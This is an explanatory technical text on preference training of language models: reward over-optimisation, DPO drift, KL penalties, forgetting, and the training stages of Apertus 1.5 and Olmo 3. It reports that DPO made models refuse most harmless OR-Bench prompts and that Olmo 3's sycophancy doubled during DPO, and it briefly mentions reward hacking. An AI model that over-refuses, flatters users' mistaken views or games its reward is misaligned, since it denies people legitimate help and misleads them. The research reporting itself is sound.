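Researchers first measured over-optimisation in online training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one reward model in place of human judges and trained a second, imperfect one on its labels. They then trained policies to score well on the imperfect model and checked the results with the first. Beyond a certain point, a higher score on the imperfect model can mean a lower score from the judge. For reinforcement learning, the judge's score followed the formula

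R(d) = d × (a − b × log d), where d = √(KL divergence from the starting model)

and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a is three times b, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 55 and the entire gain has disappeared by about 400.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of beta. As beta fell and the KL divergence grew, win rates first improved and then declined. The smallest model drifted furthest and deteriorated almost immediately. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula,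 so the formula's fit is weak evidence of a shared cause.

The researchers attribute this to the data leaving most of the policy undetermined, as in the earlier example with answers A, B and C. They trained a small network on a single preference pair, and training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data. DPO can raise the probability of a new answer that nothing has scored, whereas the online failure requires a mistaken score for a new answer.

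A falling probability for preferred answers does not by itself indicate over-optimisation. If the reference model has had SFT on the preferred answers, those answers are roughly a sample of its own output. The average log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's on these answers is then about minus the KL divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues used to predict forgetting. This average starts at zero and has to fall if the policy changes at all.

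IPO, which has a fixed target margin, drifted less than DPO at the same beta and was less prone to over-optimisation, with almost none in the largest model. Penalising length did not solve over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so long answers were only part of the cause. Since neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit rewards tracked win rates, a developer has to generate answers from several checkpoints and have them judged.

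Online training needs such checks too, although new labels, reference resets and verifiers can each reduce reward hacking.

### The reference model or the data

When GRPO trains with a verifier, its low forgetting comes mostly from training on freshly sampled answers. Forgetting stayed low without a KL penalty in Shenfeld and colleagues' runs and in most of Chen and colleagues'. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), the KL penalty had only a modest effect on retention as models learned a series of visual tasks. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that catastrophic forgetting returned in robot training when SFT replaced online reinforcement learning.

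The penalty has a limited effect because it applies only to the training prompts. If those are all mathematics problems, it penalises changes to the policy's solutions but not to how the policy writes letters. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on forgetting that depends on the KL divergence on the old task's prompts. A penalty on new prompts is a usable proxy for that divergence only when the two sets of prompts are similar.

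The reference model matters more in offline training, where there are no fresh answers to limit the policy's drift. A higher beta reduced drift in experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, as did an explicit KL penalty in experiments by Song and colleagues. The learning rate matters in both kinds of training, and researchers who compare them without varying it can mistake its effect for that of the data.

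Training on fresh answers with a reference model doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its existing abilities. Lanchantin and colleagues used both when they trained a model with online DPO on chat alone, and it became much worse at mathematics.

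## Training recipes of released models

Developers usually train a released model in several stages and can use a different method in each. Their reports show the methods working at full scale but are weak evidence about any single method, because each stage starts from the model that earlier stages produced and has its own prompts, source of judgements and amount of training.

Apertus 1.5, a pair of Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, is unusually well documented. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report scores for each model after every training stage in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, and they published the training data and code.

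### The stages of Apertus 1.5

Training started with SFT, then moved to reinforcement learning with verifiers, and then to DPO. The 8-billion-parameter model also had a short final stage of self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), meant to bring its answers closer to a published charter of principles.

The reinforcement-learning algorithm closely resembled GRPO. The policy generated eight answers to each prompt, and programs checked mathematical results, ran code against tests and verified constraints such as required formats. An answer's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of the other seven. In the earlier group with two correct answers out of eight, a correct answer would get 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and a wrong one 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. As in DAPO, the developers discarded groups whose answers all had the same reward and set the clipping limits at 0.8 and 1.28. They used no KL penalty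 or reference model. Generation and training ran asynchronously. The smaller model was trained for 480 updates on about a million answers, and the larger one for 180 updates.

The DPO stage was mostly online. At each update, the smaller model generated 12 answers to each of 256 prompts, and another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored them for helpfulness. DPO then trained the smaller model on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. One pass over 242,688 prompts took 948 updates and 2.9 million answers. The larger model went through offline DPO on a fixed dataset before its online stage, which used eight answers per prompt.

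In SDPO, the policy answers a prompt and a judging model writes a sentence or two on how the answer could follow the charter better. A frozen copy of the starting model is then given the prompt and this feedback, and assigns probabilities to the answer's tokens. Training moves the policy, which is given only the prompt, towards those probabilities, so the frozen model serves as a target, not a reference model.

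### What changed at each stage

The table follows both models through the stages. IFEval tests whether answers obey checkable instructions, and AlpacaEval is the length-corrected version:

| Measure | 8B, SFT | 8B, after RL | 8B, after DPO | 8B, after SDPO | 70B, SFT | 70B, after RL | 70B, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 80.2 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 83.5 | 90.8 | 89.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 20.0 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 42.7 | 22.6 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
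| MATH | 35.2 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 41.4 | 38.0 | 45.8 | 52.8 |
| Average of 37 development benchmarks | 47.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 52.2 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
| Average of 6 held-out benchmarks | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.6 | 51.7 | 53.2 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| Answer length in tokens | 347 | 359 | 338 | 347 | 367 | 253 | 495 |
| Refusals on OR-Bench (%) | 3.6 | 7.6 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 2.9 | 24.7 | 67.6 |

Reinforcement learning added 5.6 and 7.3 points on IFEval but little on AlpacaEval, where DPO added 12.1 and 33.5. These gains match what was rewarded, since the verifiers checked constraints and the judging model rated helpfulness.

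The IFEval gains may overstate how much better the models follow instructions in general, because the reinforcement-learning prompts included constraints taken from IFEval. The finished 70-billion-parameter model scored 22.7 points higher on IFEval than its predecessor, Apertus 1.0, but only 5.0 points higher on IFBench, another test of instruction following. The smaller model improved substantially on both.

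DPO raised mathematics scores by 4.9 points on the smaller model and 7.0 on the larger, about as much as reinforcement learning did (4.5 and 7.8), although no program checked the answers during DPO. But the reinforcement-learning runs were short, and the smaller model's scores were still rising when its run ended. DPO might have added less after a longer run.

DPO raised the two models' development averages by 5.5 and 5.9 points, compared with 2.0 and 3.1 for reinforcement learning. But almost a quarter of DPO's gain on the smaller model comes from one benchmark, CommonsenseQA, where the score fell from 50.8 to 27.6 during reinforcement learning and rose to 75.5 during DPO. On the six benchmarks that the developers did not use to choose checkpoints, DPO added 2.4 and 0.7 points and reinforcement learning added 2.0 and 2.5. None of those six measures chat, where DPO helped most.

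Reinforcement learning shortened the larger model's answers by almost a third, even though the developers did not penalise length. DPO then nearly doubled their length. The smaller model's answers became slightly shorter during DPO while its AlpacaEval score rose, so longer answers cannot explain that gain.

The worst side effect was over-refusal. After DPO, the smaller model refused 79.0% of the prompts in the hard subset of OR-Bench, up from 7.6%. These prompts resemble harmful requests, but most are harmless. Because some do deserve a refusal, Xu and colleagues treat the figures as a trend rather than a rate of mistakes. Razin and colleagues found the opposite effect, with DPO making models refuse less. The increase is also surprising because the judge in the smaller model's DPO run scored answers only for helpfulness. About 11% of the DPO prompts came from safety datasets.

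SDPO raised agreement with the charter by 9.9 points and the AlpacaEval score by 10.0, but lowered the MATH score by 3.2. The developers left it out of the larger model because mathematical performance had worsened in trials. After the release, they traced the problem to inconsistent tokeniser settings between the DPO and SDPO runs. A method's absence from a published recipe is therefore poor evidence that it does not work.

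### Choosing beta and the learning rate

For offline DPO, the developers used a length-normalised loss, which divides beta by the length of the answer. Unlike SimPO, this loss keeps the reference model. They set beta to 25, which for an answer of 250 tokens becomes 25/250 = 0.1, the usual value.

They chose it with a grid of runs on the 8-billion-parameter SFT model of Apertus 1.0. These are the changes in average score over 16 benchmarks, relative to the SFT model:

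| Beta, length-normalised | Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.6 | No gain | No gain |
| 2.5 | +3.2 | No gain | No gain |
| 5 | +4.1 | +2.5 | No gain |
| 25 | +3.5 | +5.1 | +5.5 |
| 50 | +2.6 | +3.8 | +4.4 |
| 100 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +3.2 |

The best beta depends on the learning rate. At the lowest rate shown, a beta of 5 did better than 25, but at the highest rate, 5 gave no improvement. A developer who tested beta at only one learning rate could easily pick the wrong value. With the ordinary DPO loss, the best of 60 settings had a beta of 0.05 and gained 4.1 points. The ten best settings were within half a point of one another, and none had a beta of 0.5 or more.

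Settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes. For online DPO, a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked well at 8 billion parameters. On the 70-billion-parameter SFT model of Apertus 1.0, the same settings shortened the average answer from 280 tokens to 160 and lowered the coding score from 60.5 to 44.3. The overall average still rose from 46.3 to 47.6, so checking it alone would have missed both drops. Lowering the learning rate to 2 × 10⁻⁶ and raising beta to 0.25 or 0.35 kept the coding score at its original level and raised the overall average to about 49.

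### Offline, online and combined DPO

The offline dataset took more generation than either online run. Twenty-four models, with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters, each answered about 260,000 prompts, for a total of 6.2 million answers. A large judging model scored every answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the best answer to each prompt was paired with the worst. The preferred answers averaged 4.90 and the rejected ones 1.13. The dataset can be reused in any number of later runs, unlike the online answers. The judge was one of the 24 models and wrote 21.6% of the preferred answers, so it may have favoured its own writing.

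Xu and colleagues compared four ways of using DPO on an intermediate version of the smaller model, which had been through SFT but not reinforcement learning:

| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Development average | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 78.2 | 20.4 | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Offline DPO | 80.8 | 49.9 | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.9 | 38.6 | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Offline, then online | 85.0 | 49.4 | 55.4 | 53.5 |
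| Offline and online pairs in every update | 85.0 | 41.1 | 55.5 | 53.8 |

Offline DPO scored well above online DPO on AlpacaEval, the reverse of what Lanchantin and colleagues found. The source of the offline answers probably explains the difference. Lanchantin and colleagues took theirs from the starting model, whereas many of the preferred answers here came from far larger models and were better than anything the policy was likely to write. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the offline and online runs also differed in judge, learning rate and length normalisation.

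Both combinations had higher averages than either method alone. But when the developers repeated the comparison on the final SFT checkpoints, online DPO matched the mixture, so they used only online DPO for the smaller model.

In an earlier set of runs, a bug caused the supposedly online runs to draw all their answers from the starting model instead of the current policy. They still gained up to 4.4 points, compared with 3.7 for offline DPO on other models' answers. Some of the benefit credited to online training may therefore come from using answers that resemble the policy's own, as Tang and colleagues' experiments also suggested.

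Offline and online DPO corrected different faults in the larger model. After reinforcement learning, its answers were short, at 253 tokens, and 10.6% of its outputs degenerated into repetition. Online DPO alone reduced the repetition rate to 2.2% but shortened the answers to 231 tokens. Offline DPO alone lengthened the answers to 501 tokens but left the repetition rate at 10.6%. Running offline DPO and then online DPO produced answers of 495 tokens and a repetition rate of 3.3%.

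A DPO stage usually measures its log-ratios from its own starting checkpoint. If each stage does so here, this sequence also resets the reference model, which lets the policy move further from the reinforcement-learning checkpoint.

How much a training stage appears to improve instruction following depends on its position in the recipe. Online DPO raised the smaller model's IFEval score by 5.9 points when applied directly after SFT, slightly more than reinforcement learning with constraint checkers did, but by only 3.8 points when applied after reinforcement learning. The two stages together gained 9.4 points, less than the 11.5-point sum of their separate gains. Offline DPO after SFT left the score unchanged.

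### The opposite order in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3 recipe uses SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same order for the institute's next models, with verifiers for mathematics and for constraints on the answer. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) kept this order and extended reinforcement learning to code and general chat, using an algorithm built on GRPO.

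Ettinger and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved their reasoning model more when it followed DPO than when it followed SFT directly, possibly because a policy that already solves some of the harder problems produces more groups with unequal rewards. The result supports including a DPO stage before reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that this order is better than the Apertus order. Testing that would require swapping the two stages while holding the model, data and amount of training constant.

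The Apertus and Olmo 3 teams used nearly the same preference prompts, since Apertus took its prompts from the Olmo 3 dataset and discarded the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the Olmo 3 pairs were made. In 125,000 of them, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and no judge compared the two. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more covered multi-turn conversations.

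Pairing a strong model's answer with a weak model's relies on the delta learning hypothesis that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than how good the better one is. The Apertus developers cite the same hypothesis as their reason for pairing the best answer with the worst. Both datasets differ from the original DPO recipe, in which the policy's starting model writes both answers.

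Large gaps can also have unintended effects. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate of sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken view, more than doubled during DPO, and reinforcement learning did not undo the increase. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs produced less sycophancy than training on only the strong–weak pairs, so how the pairs were made accounts for part of the effect.

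DPO can also shorten answers, although it lengthened those of the larger Apertus model. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the lengths of the paired answers to encourage brevity, and the model's answers stayed brief through reinforcement learning.

### The KL penalty and KTO in these recipes

Other recent models besides Apertus 1.5 have dropped the KL penalty from reinforcement learning. Ackermann and colleagues cite Olmo 3 and GLM-4.5 as examples among models trained with rule-based rewards. They say developers drop the penalty because it slows training and may not improve the result. Michael Noukhovitch, a co-author, was also a core contributor to Olmo 3.

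The effect of this omission on the finished model depends on the order of stages. In Apertus 1.5, the DPO stage came after reinforcement learning and used a reference model again, and its judge rewarded qualities that the verifiers did not check. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning comes last, so no later stage can correct any drift it causes.

Neither the Apertus 1.5 recipe nor the Allen Institute's recipes include KTO. Their developers had little need for a method that learns from unpaired labels, because they could generate as many answers to a prompt as they wanted and have a model compare them to produce pairs for DPO. The binary judgements in these recipes came mostly from verifiers, and the developers used those judgements for reinforcement learning.
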